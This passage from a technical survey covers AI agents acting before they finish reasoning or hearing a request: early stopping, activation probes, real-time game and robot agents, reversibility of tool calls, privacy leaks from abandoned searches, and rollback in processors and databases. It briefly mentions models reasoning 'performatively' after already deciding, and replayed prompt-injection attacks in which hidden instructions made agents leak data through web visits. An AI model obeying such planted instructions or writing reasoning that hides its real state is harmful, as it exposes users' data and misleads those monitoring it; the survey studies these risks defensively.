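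Errors can also cluster. Zhou and colleagues took 379 places in a model's reasoning where it already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but the model kept the right answer all four times from 348 of those places. A few problems accounted for most of the losses. If the errors from stopping early cluster in the same way, a user with an unusual kind of request could encounter them repeatedly even though the average error rate is low.

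The exact moment of stopping also matters. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction ("Wait, I made an error earlier") at 90 points where the model had the right answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning.

The confidence score is an average, so one uncertain token may barely lower it. In a hypothetical 40-token mail call, the model might be 99.9% sure of 39 tokens but only 50% sure of the one that distinguishes Dana from Daniel. DEER's formula gives a confidence of 0.987, well above the threshold. PUMA uses a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, but the result is still 0.982, just enough to pass. Yang and colleagues noticed this effect in programming tasks, where long stretches of predictable code hide the uncertain parts. For a tool call, a harness could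 instead check the least certain token in each important argument.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Researchers can also look for an answer inside the model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. In some runs, the probe found the answer early and the model kept writing as if it were undecided, which the paper calls performative reasoning. In others, the probe's confidence changed along with the written argument.

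*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for a model's yes-or-no answer in its activations before it has written any reasoning. It averages the activations at the last token of the prompt for questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference serves as a probe, which predicts "yes" if the activations for a new question point in the same direction.

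These questions have only a few possible answers, so a probe may be detecting a good first guess. More precise answers seem to appear later. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cites a study in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the model completed them. Many tool calls are more like the tasks in that study, since they need an exact amount, address or file name.

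Being able to read an answer from a model's activations also doesn't prove that the model has decided, because activations can contain information that the model never uses. A stronger test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. The text after an early answer can still be useful, because the model may be checking the answer and may change it. Whether that text helps someone monitor the agent is a separate question.

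Above all, a settled answer can be wrong. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 100 research questions and compared its activations at the fourth step. When the activations were similar across runs, the runs also tended to have similar lengths, at least on easy questions. But average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer. A harness that stopped whenever the agent seemed settled would have treated both groups alike.

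### When waiting is also an action

Zhou and colleagues' framework gives a simple condition for when more reasoning is worthwhile:

$$\Phi - \pi > \lambda K$$

Here π is the chance that the agent is right if it acts now, Φ is the chance that it will be right if it finishes reasoning, K is the expected amount of further reasoning, and λ is the penalty for each unit of it. Suppose ten more seconds of reasoning would raise the chance of being right from 70% to 75%. If nothing changes in the meantime, the wait is probably worth it. If each second of delay is as bad as a one-point drop in the chance of success, the agent would lose ten points to gain five, so it should act now.

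*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) presents three games built to study this trade-off. The agent crosses a busy road in Freeway, collects apples that soon disappear in Snake, and cooks with a partner in Overcooked. Each game moves on after the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the player stands still in Overcooked or keeps moving in the same direction in the other two games.

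They compared three designs. The reactive agent uses a fast model, DeepSeek V3, to choose an action at every step. The planning agent uses a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, which may take several steps to plan a sequence of actions. AgileThinker runs both at once. Its planner reasons continuously. Near the end of each step, its reactive model reads the latest game state and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action.

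As the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the planning agent followed a plan based on an old position and ran into a wall. The reactive agent coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

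Cutting the reasoning model off at a token limit didn't solve the problem. In one comparison, the cutoff usually left the model with no valid action, so it scored 0.01, while the fast model scored 0.39.

Wen and colleagues also ran the games by the clock:

| Design | Score in Freeway | Score in Snake | Score in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
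| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Each step in this test lasted six minutes, so the results support combining the two models but don't show that the agent could cross a real road. AgileThinker's reactive model also acts on reasoning that the planner may be about to reject, and its moves can't be undone.

### Training under time pressure

AgileThinker's designers set the division of time between its two models in advance. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single model to choose when to act. They used Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and made three changes to ordinary training: the game kept moving while the model reasoned, new game states entered its context mid-reasoning, and the time per step shrank gradually during training.

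The second change deals with stale information. Without it, a model can finish reasoning about a car's position after the car has moved. In Snake, with 200 tokens per step, adding this change raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94. With only 50 tokens per step, it helped little, and the gradual increase in pressure helped more, raising the score from 0.60 to 0.85.

In Frogger, another road-crossing game, Schneider and colleagues also distinguished failures where the agent made a wrong move from failures where a car hit it while it was still reasoning.

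| Training | Tokens per step | Games won | Lost by a wrong move | Lost by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 400 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| No time pressure | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Gradually rising pressure | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Gradually rising pressure | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

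The fixed limit eliminated losses from delay, but under high pressure it led to losses from wrong moves instead. The model trained under rising pressure made some errors of each kind but won far more often. The first model lost every game at 50 tokens per step, but a designer who counts only wrong moves would prefer it because it made none.

The new method also clearly beat AgileThinker, though under conditions different from those in Wen and colleagues' tests. Both used the small Qwen model, and each step lasted 50 to 400 tokens instead of thousands. Schneider and colleagues measured time only in tokens and tested only simple two-dimensional games. Their training also requires control over how fast the world moves, which is impossible outside a simulation.

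### Planning a robot's next movements during the current ones

A robot arm needs a new command many times a second, but the large models that control such robots are too slow to compute each one separately, so they produce a short sequence of movements, called a chunk. If the robot finishes one chunk before the model starts on the next, the robot pauses. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, avoid the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

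The old and new action chunks may not fit together. For example, the old one might move the arm over an obstacle while the new one moves it underneath. Either route works, but switching halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes the same problem.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, starts from what the robot is certain to do. If computing a chunk takes as long as d movements, the robot will have made the next d movements of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method treats these as fixed and generates the rest to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. The model builds each chunk from random noise in several rounds. In every round, a correction pulls the new movements towards the old ones, with a strength that depends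 on their position. For movements that appear in both chunks but are not yet fixed, the weight is

$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

where i is the movement's position, counted from zero, H is the length of a chunk, and s is the number of movements at the end of the new chunk that the old one does not cover. In an example with H = 16, s = 5 and d = 4, the weights are as follows:

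| Movements in the new chunk | Status | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Fixed, because the robot makes them during the computation | 1 |
| 5 to 11 | The old chunk has a plan for them, but it can change | 0.71, falling to 0.01 |
| 12 to 16 | Beyond the end of the old chunk | 0 |

The robot keeps to its current route at first and has more freedom later. Fixing only the first movements was less reliable because, when the delay was short, they gave the model too little guidance and it could still switch routes.

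Black and colleagues tested a two-armed robot for a total of 28 hours on six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. The robot made a movement every 20 milliseconds, and computing a chunk took about as long as six movements. With 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, real-time chunking worked as well as before. A robot that paused between chunks became steadily less productive as the delay grew. When the robot averaged chunks, the added delay made its arms shake so much that a safety mechanism stopped them.

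The robot also made fewer mistakes with real-time chunking than with pausing, even after the researchers subtracted the length of the pauses. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in final score on the candle-lighting task, the only one in which the robot couldn't try again after a failure.

The correction adds about 21 milliseconds of computing time per chunk in these tests. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) instead aims to train the model to continue smoothly from the previous chunk.

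The robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. If it starts computing a new chunk every 25 steps and each computation takes six steps, an object that appears just after the robot has observed its surroundings may not affect its movements for 31 steps, or 0.62 seconds. During that time the arm follows a plan that doesn't account for the object, so a robot working near people needs a separate, faster way to stop.

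## Which early actions cannot be undone

How sure an agent should be before it acts early depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A robot arm that moves too soon may injure someone, but a premature search by a voice agent usually wastes a fraction of a second.

### A threshold for acting early

An agent that has heard part of a request can act on its best guess or wait for the rest. Let g be the time that acting early saves if the guess is right, and k the extra cost, compared with waiting, if the guess is wrong. Both are in the same unit, such as seconds of the user's time. If the guess is right with probability p, acting early gains on average

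$$p\,g - (1-p)\,k$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{k}{g+k}$$

Suppose a user says "Send the report to Dana... no, to Daniel", and starting early saves the agent two seconds. If the agent has only begun searching for Dana's address, dropping the search takes about 0.1 seconds. If it has already sent Dana the report, the user might need five minutes to explain the mistake, and if the report is confidential, the damage might be as bad as losing ten hours of work.

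| Early action | Saving if right | Extra cost if wrong | Chance of being right must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Dana's address | 2 s | 0.1 s | 4.8% |
| Send Dana a routine report | 2 s | 300 s | 99.3% |
| Send Dana a confidential report | 2 s | 36,000 s | 99.994% |

The agent can start the search on a weak guess, but it should send the routine report early only if fewer than about 1 in 150 of the guesses behind such reports are wrong.

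The agent often doesn't know k. If it can't tell routine reports from confidential ones, and 1 in 100 is confidential, a mistake loses an average of 657 seconds and the threshold rises to 99.7%. More than half of that average comes from the rare confidential reports, which are also the ones a designer is most likely to overlook.

The agent's estimate of p may also be too high. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had an agent list the calls it might need and estimate how likely it was to use each one. On one set of tasks, the average estimate was 39%, but the agent used only 18% of the calls. On a larger set, the figures were 35% and 11%. For a call that saves two seconds when right and loses one second when wrong, the threshold is 33%. At the estimated 39%, an early start appears to save 0.17 seconds per call, but at the true 18% it loses 0.46. Overconfidence loses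 more time with the routine report. An agent that is right 97% of the time but believes it is right 99.5% of the time would send the report early and lose an average of seven seconds per message.

The rule also treats each action separately, although the harm from a mistake can depend on what the agent does next. An agent that books a flight early may then book a hotel for the same dates, so a mistake in the flight means paying to cancel both. Deleting an old backup does much more harm if no new one follows. The harness has to apply the rule to linked actions as a group.

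Finally, some mistakes would happen even if the agent waited. In Lin and colleagues' tests, one voice system waited until the traveller had finished and still searched for flights to Rome instead of Milan. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages early and gets 30 recipients wrong, but would have got 25 of those wrong even after hearing the whole request. Waiting would prevent only five of the errors, so this agent needs better understanding more than extra time. Only those five count against acting early, so the relevant p is 99.5%, not 97%, and the routine report passes the test.

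### The value of waiting

Economists studied a similar choice in decisions about land in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry (1974) showed that the usual comparison of average costs and benefits favours irreversible projects too much because it leaves out what people could learn by waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents the idea as a two-period model. A landowner can build in the first period or wait. Building is permanent. A landowner who waited learns at the start of the second period what the untouched land is worth, and can then choose again.

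For example, a town might build on a wetland now or in ten years. Building now brings in $10 million in the first decade and $50 million in the second. If the town waits, it earns nothing in the first decade but can still earn $50 million in the second by building then. In the second decade, the wetland itself is equally likely to be worth $90 million, because it prevents floods, or nothing.

| Plan | First decade | Second decade, on average | Total |
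|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Keep the wetland whatever happens | $0 | $45 million | $45 million |
| Build in ten years whatever happens | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Wait, then choose | $0 | $70 million | $70 million |

An analyst who looks only at averages would compare the first three plans and build now. But a town that waits can keep the wetland if it is worth $90 million and build for $50 million if it isn't, which comes to $70 million on average. The value of waiting for the information is the difference between choosing after learning and choosing before:

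$$E[\max(B_{\text{build}}, B_{\text{keep}})] - \max(E[B_{\text{build}}],\, E[B_{\text{keep}}])$$

Here B is the benefit of each choice in the second decade, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the example, the value is 70 − 50, or $20 million. It is never negative, because someone who has the information can still make the choice they would have made without it, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher shows that it equals the value financial economists had separately worked out for the option to postpone an investment.

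Waiting would be the worse choice if building now brought in $25 million in the first decade. The argument for waiting also depends on irreversibility. If the town could remove the buildings and restore the wetland for free, it could build now, earn the $10 million and still choose again later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as ingredients of the argument.

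An agent could make the analyst's mistake with the message to Dana by comparing sending the report now with never sending it. If Dana is the right recipient 80% of the time, sending it now may well be better than never sending it, but the agent should compare it with sending the report two seconds later, when the user has finished. The threshold rule avoids this mistake because it measures k against waiting rather than against doing nothing.

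Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built. That assumption holds for a correction the user is about to speak, but less so for a mistake the user will notice only after seeing the agent's work, such as an old draft attached to a message. In that case the agent learns nothing by waiting, and it does better to show the user the message before sending it.

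### How far an agent can adapt to a change of mind

People also change their minds long after they finish speaking. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues argue that how well an agent can adapt to such changes depends on how reversible its earlier actions were. A more capable model can plan the remaining work better, but it can't take back an e-mail that has already been sent.

How well an agent can adapt to a new instruction depends on which of four classes the conflicting earlier action belongs to. If the action changed nothing or is exactly reversible, adapting takes little or no extra work. If it is compensable, the agent must compensate for it, whatever method it uses. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction.

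To reduce the harm from actions that are hard to undo, designers have to change the tools or the sequence of the work, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or by leaving payments until last. An agent that acts early increases the risk of harm because it takes these actions when the user is more likely to change the request.

Zhai and colleagues measure a task's flexibility by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that change nothing or whose effects can be exactly reversed. An agent with 15 such tools out of 20 has a ratio of 0.75. The measure is rough because it counts each tool once, however often the agent uses it. One payment tool among 20 barely lowers the ratio, even if the task consists entirely of making payments.

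They also propose a rule for deciding how much work to discard, called earliest-conflict rollback:

1. Go through the agent's actions from the beginning and find the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instruction. A language model judges each conflict.
2. Keep everything before that action.
3. Reverse or compensate for that action and every later one, as far as possible.
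4. Cut the agent's context back to the same point and plan the rest of the task under the new instruction.

The proof that this choice minimizes the work the agent has to undo and repeat is short. The agent can't keep the conflicting action, and going back further would add to that work. However, the proof covers only plans that keep an unbroken stretch of work from the start. Suppose an agent has proposed an indoor dinner to the guests and then ordered a cake, and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. The rule cancels both the proposal and the cake, although the cake would suit either event.

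Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent planned an event, arranged a trip or published a report, and a simulated user changed the request partway through. A language model then scored the outcome from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the seven methods.

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew of the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
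| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Continue with the new instruction, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as earliest-conflict rollback, with about the same quality. In one run, the user replaced an indoor dinner with a barbecue after the agent had sent its proposal. Rollback kept eight steps of research and drafting and compensated only for the proposal. With a full restart, the agent ran out of steps before it finished.

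The design of the experiment explains much of this ratio. The user's change always contradicted the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and came just after it, so the rule never had to discard much more than one step, whereas a restart discarded every step. The researchers varied the timing in a separate simulation without a real language model. When the change came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the rule discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded 7.67, or 3.7 times as many.

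The rule preserved completed steps but used 17% more tokens than a restart. Its advantage over simply continuing came mostly from changes that narrowed the task, such as a new budget limit, where it scored 2.72 and continuing scored 1.92. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rule still discarded few steps, but its quality score was 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a restart and 2.08 for ignoring the change.

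All the tools were simulated, and the researchers had labelled each one with its class in advance, so the agent never had to find out, for example, whether a real hotel would refund a booking.

### Why labels depend on context and time

In practice, such labels are hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is hard to recover from if the repair needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. They call an action restorable only if it meets three conditions:

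- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent already has the authority to put that state back.
- Nobody outside has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

An agent that changes a permission setting may lack the right to change it back, even if a log records exactly what the setting was before.

Waghmare and Sufi tested several actions that appear to have a simple undo.

| Action | Apparent undo | When it failed |
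|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore the saved copy | After a later edit by someone else, which the restoration erased |
| Create a database table | Delete the table | After someone had added a row, which the deletion erased |
| Close a browser tab with unsaved text | Reopen the tab | In Safari for all unsaved text, and in Chromium and Firefox for text in a rich-text editor |
| Save a version of a project in Git while merging two versions | Step back to the previous version | Always in this situation, because Git lost its record of the unfinished merge |

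The first two failures depend on when the action is undone. Deleting the table immediately after the agent creates it is harmless. Once a colleague has added a row, deleting the table still returns the database to its earlier state, but it destroys the colleague's work. A label assigned in advance can't account for later changes, so the harness has to check for them just before it undoes anything. In the file tests, a harness that refused to restore a file after any later edit always protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the two sets of changes solved the problem when they affected different paragraphs.

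Tool makers often supply their own labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes optional hints about whether a tool only reads and whether it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their five classes and compared the results with their own labels for 481 tools. The classifications differed for 118 tools. In 20 cases, a harness that relied on the hints would have skipped an approval that the researchers' labels required.

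Their labels are uncertain too. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance. Sufi agreed with the original label for only 75 of 148 tools. Of the 31 tools originally labelled restorable, Sufi kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to classes for actions that are harder to undo. Part of the disagreement was about scope, such as whether to count a notification that goes out automatically when a file changes.

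Sources disagree even on how to classify a sent e-mail. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible if the content was deliberately sent to outsiders, since deleting the message later doesn't make the readers forget it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also gives an e-mail to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

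Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions are rare, making up 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly work on files that they can restore. Claude also labeled each call in isolation, so it couldn't tell from a call to delete a file whether a backup existed.

### Searching for a way back

A harness can check whether an action is reversible when the agent proposes it, rather than relying on a fixed label. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A person first writes down how each tool's effects might be reversed. Before each call that changes something, the system uses a current record of bookings, orders and other data to search for a sequence of steps that would undo the call. It scores each step by the kind of reversal available.

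| What could reverse the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing, because the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| Nothing, because the effect has left the system, as with a message | 0 |

Here w is the rule-writer's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the loss reflects things like a cancellation fee. If the confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.855. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, so one message to an outsider reduces the whole sequence's score to zero. POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80.

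Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the airline tasks, it raised the average scores of four of the models by 0.11 to 0.18 points each, out of 1. But across all three companies, it helped in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company.

POLAR did worst in the shop, where it often blocked returns and exchanges because their effects leave the system. One model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 after POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return. Some of these blocks were probably right, but when a customer has clearly asked for a return, the action is very likely to be right, so the agent may be justified in going ahead even though a mistake would be expensive. In the threshold rule, POLAR's score is a rough guide to k but contains no information about p.

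Even on airline tasks, POLAR's gains may come from blocking more changes rather than from searching for ways to undo them. The airline's tools include no exact reversals, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact reversals blocked almost every change. With one of the models, this version gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

### What an abandoned search reveals

Searches and lookups can also do lasting harm, even though they change nothing, because whoever runs the search engine or database learns what the agent asked for.

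In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a user asks, "What's the penalty for breaking my lease early?" The agent searches for the relevant tenant law. To save time, it also searches for available apartments and asks another service for current interest rates on personal loans, in case the user wants these next. The answer uses only the first search, but by then the other requests are in the records of outside companies. Those requests suggest that the user wants to move and is short of money, though the user said neither.

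The paper's name for such a request is a ghost tool call: an abandoned call that someone outside the system can observe. It measures the extra exposure by comparing two lists:

$$\Delta = O(S) \setminus O(C)$$

S contains every call the agent sent, C contains only the calls it used, and O is what an observer would record for each set. The symbol \ means "except for", so Δ is what the observer learns only because the agent acted early. In the lease example, Δ consists of the apartment search and the request for loan rates. A call the agent uses adds almost nothing to Δ, because the service would have received it anyway, although its early timing may reveal something.

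Rollback can't remove this exposure. The harness can delete the results of the loan request and remove the request from the agent's context, but it can't change the lender's log. Any protection therefore has to act before the agent sends the call. Hooper and colleagues restrict voice agents to read-only tools, which prevents unwanted changes but would still let the loan request through. Spectre attacks exploit a similar gap in processors by reading traces left by discarded work.

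Mohammadi and colleagues tested how much an observer could learn from the calls that reached outside services. Each task had a hidden sensitive topic, such as a health or money problem. Claude Opus 4.7 played the observer and tried to pick the topic from a list after seeing those calls. For the first test, the researchers wrote 30 tasks and fixed the calls that the agent would finally use, so the methods differed only in how they handled early calls. In two further tests, a language model planned the calls. Random guessing would succeed 3.3% of the time with 30 topics and 0.7% with 150.

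| Handling of early calls | Topic found, fixed plan | Topic found, live planner, 30 tasks | Topic found, live planner, 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no early calls | 44% | 34% | 8.0% |
| Send all early calls | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Send early calls only to read-only tools | 97% | 49% | 12.4% |
| Send all, then clean the agent's records | 97% | 50% | 10.4% |
| Rewrite sensitive calls in general terms before sending | 53% | 4% | 2.9% |
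| Use a private local substitute | 42% | 0% | 0% |

With a fixed plan, early calls raised the observer's success from 44% to 97%. The read-only restriction and later cleaning made no difference. The two methods that helped most either changed the call before it was sent or stopped it from being sent.

With a live planner, early calls made much less difference. The observer's success rose by 15 percentage points on the 30 tasks and by only 2.4 on the 150, where the increase could be due to chance. The fixed-plan test shows how much early calls can reveal when the calls the agent needs reveal little, rather than how much a typical agent reveals.

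The figures in the last two rows also need some care. With a live planner, both methods did better than making no early calls, so they must also have hidden some calls the agent needed. When the agent needed an early call, the private substitute's result replaced the real one. In one test with 150 tasks, the outside services received no calls. That protects the user, but an agent can't rely on a private substitute for today's loan rates.

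Nonetheless, Mohammadi and colleagues found little cost to the quality of the answers. On 30 tasks, a language model judged how well each method had done and gave these average scores out of 1:

| Handling of early calls | Task success | Topic found |
|---|---|---|
| Make no early calls | 0.83 | 7% |
| Send all early calls | 0.78 | 26% |
| Rewrite sensitive calls | 0.79 | 3% |
| Use a private local substitute | 0.79 | 0% |

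The differences in task success are too small to distinguish from chance. Protection also kept most of the time saving. When the agent used several tools at once, sending all early calls cut the median time by 12.3%, rewriting them cut it by 11.3%, and using local substitutes cut it by 9.6%.

Removing names and other personal details was not enough to protect the user's privacy, because a search without them, such as "tenant rights lease termination penalty", still reveals the user's problem. In a small test with nine tasks, an observer identified the topic in all nine when shown the tools' names and arguments, in five when shown their names and web addresses, and in three when shown only their names. The agent's own logs are also a risk, since an observer who saw shortened log entries did almost as well as one who saw the full requests.

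Rewriting depends on recognising which calls are sensitive, and the prototype could not do this. It labelled every argument "intent-revealing", regardless of its content. This is safe for privacy, but the experiment therefore didn't test whether a system can tell sensitive calls from the rest.

A read-only call can also leak private data directly, for example inside a web address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material an agent read, and examined 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular call. A rule that required approval only for calls that change something would have caught 18 of them. A rule that also treated web visits as possible leaks, once the agent had read any data, would have caught all 29. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the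 first rule.

The threshold for starting a search early is higher than 4.8% when the search is sensitive. If the user would rather wait ten seconds than reveal an interest in loans, a wrong guess is as bad as a delay of 10.1 seconds instead of 0.1, and the agent should be more than 83% sure that it will need the loan rates. In the live tests, the agent used fewer than one in five of the calls it proposed. It can still search for tenant law at once, because the user asked for that.

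## How processors, databases and distributed systems undo provisional work

Designers of processors, databases and large simulations had to decide long ago what a system may do before it can confirm that the action is correct. Most of their designs either hold back a new value until it is confirmed or keep the old value so the system can restore it.

### Processors

A programmer can assume that each instruction in a program finishes before the next one begins. A pipelined processor saves time by overlapping instructions, so one may start before earlier ones have finished (Smith and Pleszkun, 1985, *Implementation of Precise Interrupts in Pipelined Processors*).

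Suppose a program has a slow division just before a quick addition. The processor finishes the addition first, and then the division turns out to be by zero. If the addition has already overwritten a register, one of the processor's small internal stores, the program stops in a state it could never have reached by running its instructions in order. The operating system has no sound point from which to restart it.

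*Implementing precise interrupts in pipelined processors* (Smith and Pleszkun, 1988) evaluates five ways to implement precise interrupts. The simplest forces instructions to finish in program order. A reorder buffer lets them finish in any order, but copies each result into its register only after all earlier instructions have finished. With a history buffer, the result goes into the register at once, and the buffer keeps the old value in case the processor has to restore it.

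The same equipment lets the processor guess. A branch is an instruction that chooses what the program does next, such as "if the balance covers the payment, subtract the payment". The balance may take a long time to arrive from main memory, so the processor predicts the choice, usually from how the same branch went before, and continues without waiting. *CS425 Computer Systems Architecture*, a university lecture, points out that recovering from a wrong prediction is the same problem as recovering from the failed division.

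In the payment example, the processor treats each step differently while the comparison is unfinished:

| Step | Before the processor knows the balance is high enough |
|---|---|
| Subtract the payment from the balance | Runs, and the result goes into a spare register |
| Write the new balance to memory | Waits in a store buffer |
| Read the balance again, later in the program | Runs, and takes the value from the store buffer |

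If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards everything after the branch, including the waiting write, so the wrong balance never reaches memory. It then follows the other path.

*The Mips R10000 superscalar microprocessor* (Yeager, 1996) describes a commercial chip that could take in four instructions per cycle and run them out of order and beyond unresolved branches. The instructions still "graduated", meaning that their results became final, in program order. According to NPTEL's lecture *MIPS R10000*, the chip kept a list of up to 32 unfinished instructions. When the list was full, the chip had to stop preparing new ones, which limited how much work a wrong guess could waste.

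### Databases

A database groups related reads and writes into a transaction. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, requires that a transaction either commit, after which its effects last, or abort, which leaves none of them in place. Databases usually keep simultaneous transactions from interfering by locking each record while it is in use, which makes other transactions wait.

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, argue that locks are often unnecessary. If two processes each pick one of n records at random, they need a lock only about once in n transactions. Their alternative lets every transaction go ahead and looks for conflicts afterwards, in three phases:

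1. **Read.** The transaction reads whatever it needs, but writes only to private copies. The database keeps a list of what it read and wrote.
2. **Validate.** The database checks whether any transaction that committed in the meantime changed something this one had read.
3. **Write.** If there is no conflict, the private copies replace the originals. Otherwise the database discards them and the transaction starts again.

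In the simplest version, transactions validate and write one at a time. Transaction j passes if, for every transaction i that committed after j began,

$$W_i \cap R_j = \varnothing$$

where W_i is the set of records that i wrote and R_j is the set that j read. The condition means that the two sets have nothing in common.

Suppose two customers try to book the last seat on a flight. Both transactions read "1 seat left", and each writes a booking in its private copy. The first to validate gets the seat. The other fails validation because the seat count it read has since changed, so it starts again and finds the flight full.

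Kung and Robinson treat returning the answer to a query as a write, even though it changes nothing in the database. If a customer's query finds one seat left, the database therefore has to validate that answer before the customer sees it.

This method suits short transactions. If conflicting changes arrive at random at a rate r, a transaction that reads its data at the start and takes time t passes with probability e^(−rt). With one such change every ten minutes on average, a one-second transaction passes 99.8% of the time, but a 20-minute agent run would pass only 13.5% of the time. If a long transaction keeps failing, Kung and Robinson propose running it once while all others wait, which is equivalent to locking the whole database.

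Starting again works only if the failed attempt had no effect outside the database. Gray therefore sorts actions into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a customer's record, must be undone, so the database logs the old value and can restore it. Real actions, such as handing out cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps, cannot be undone.

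When a transaction calls for a real-world action, the database only records the request at first, then carries it out after the transaction commits. Each record has a number so that, if the system crashes and processes the records again, it can identify those it has already handled.

### Sagas

A database also has to hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. Otherwise a second transaction could read a changed record, act on it and commit. If the first transaction then aborted, the database would have to undo the second too, but couldn't because the second had already committed.

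Hiding changes is practical for a second or two. It isn't practical for a travel booking that takes days and involves an airline, a hotel and a car-hire company, each with its own database. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, propose splitting such a job into a series of ordinary transactions, called a saga. Each one commits as soon as it finishes. If a later one fails, the system runs compensating transactions for those that have already committed, normally in reverse order:

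$$T_1,\; T_2,\; \ldots,\; T_j,\; C_j,\; \ldots,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

Here T_j is the last transaction that succeeded and C_j is its compensation. If T_1 books a flight, T_2 books a hotel, and T_3 fails to hire a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones, for example if the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight.

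A saga guarantees that the system either completes the job or runs the compensations, but the compensations may not restore the original state. If a trip booking fails partway through, for example, the customer could still be charged two cancellation fees.

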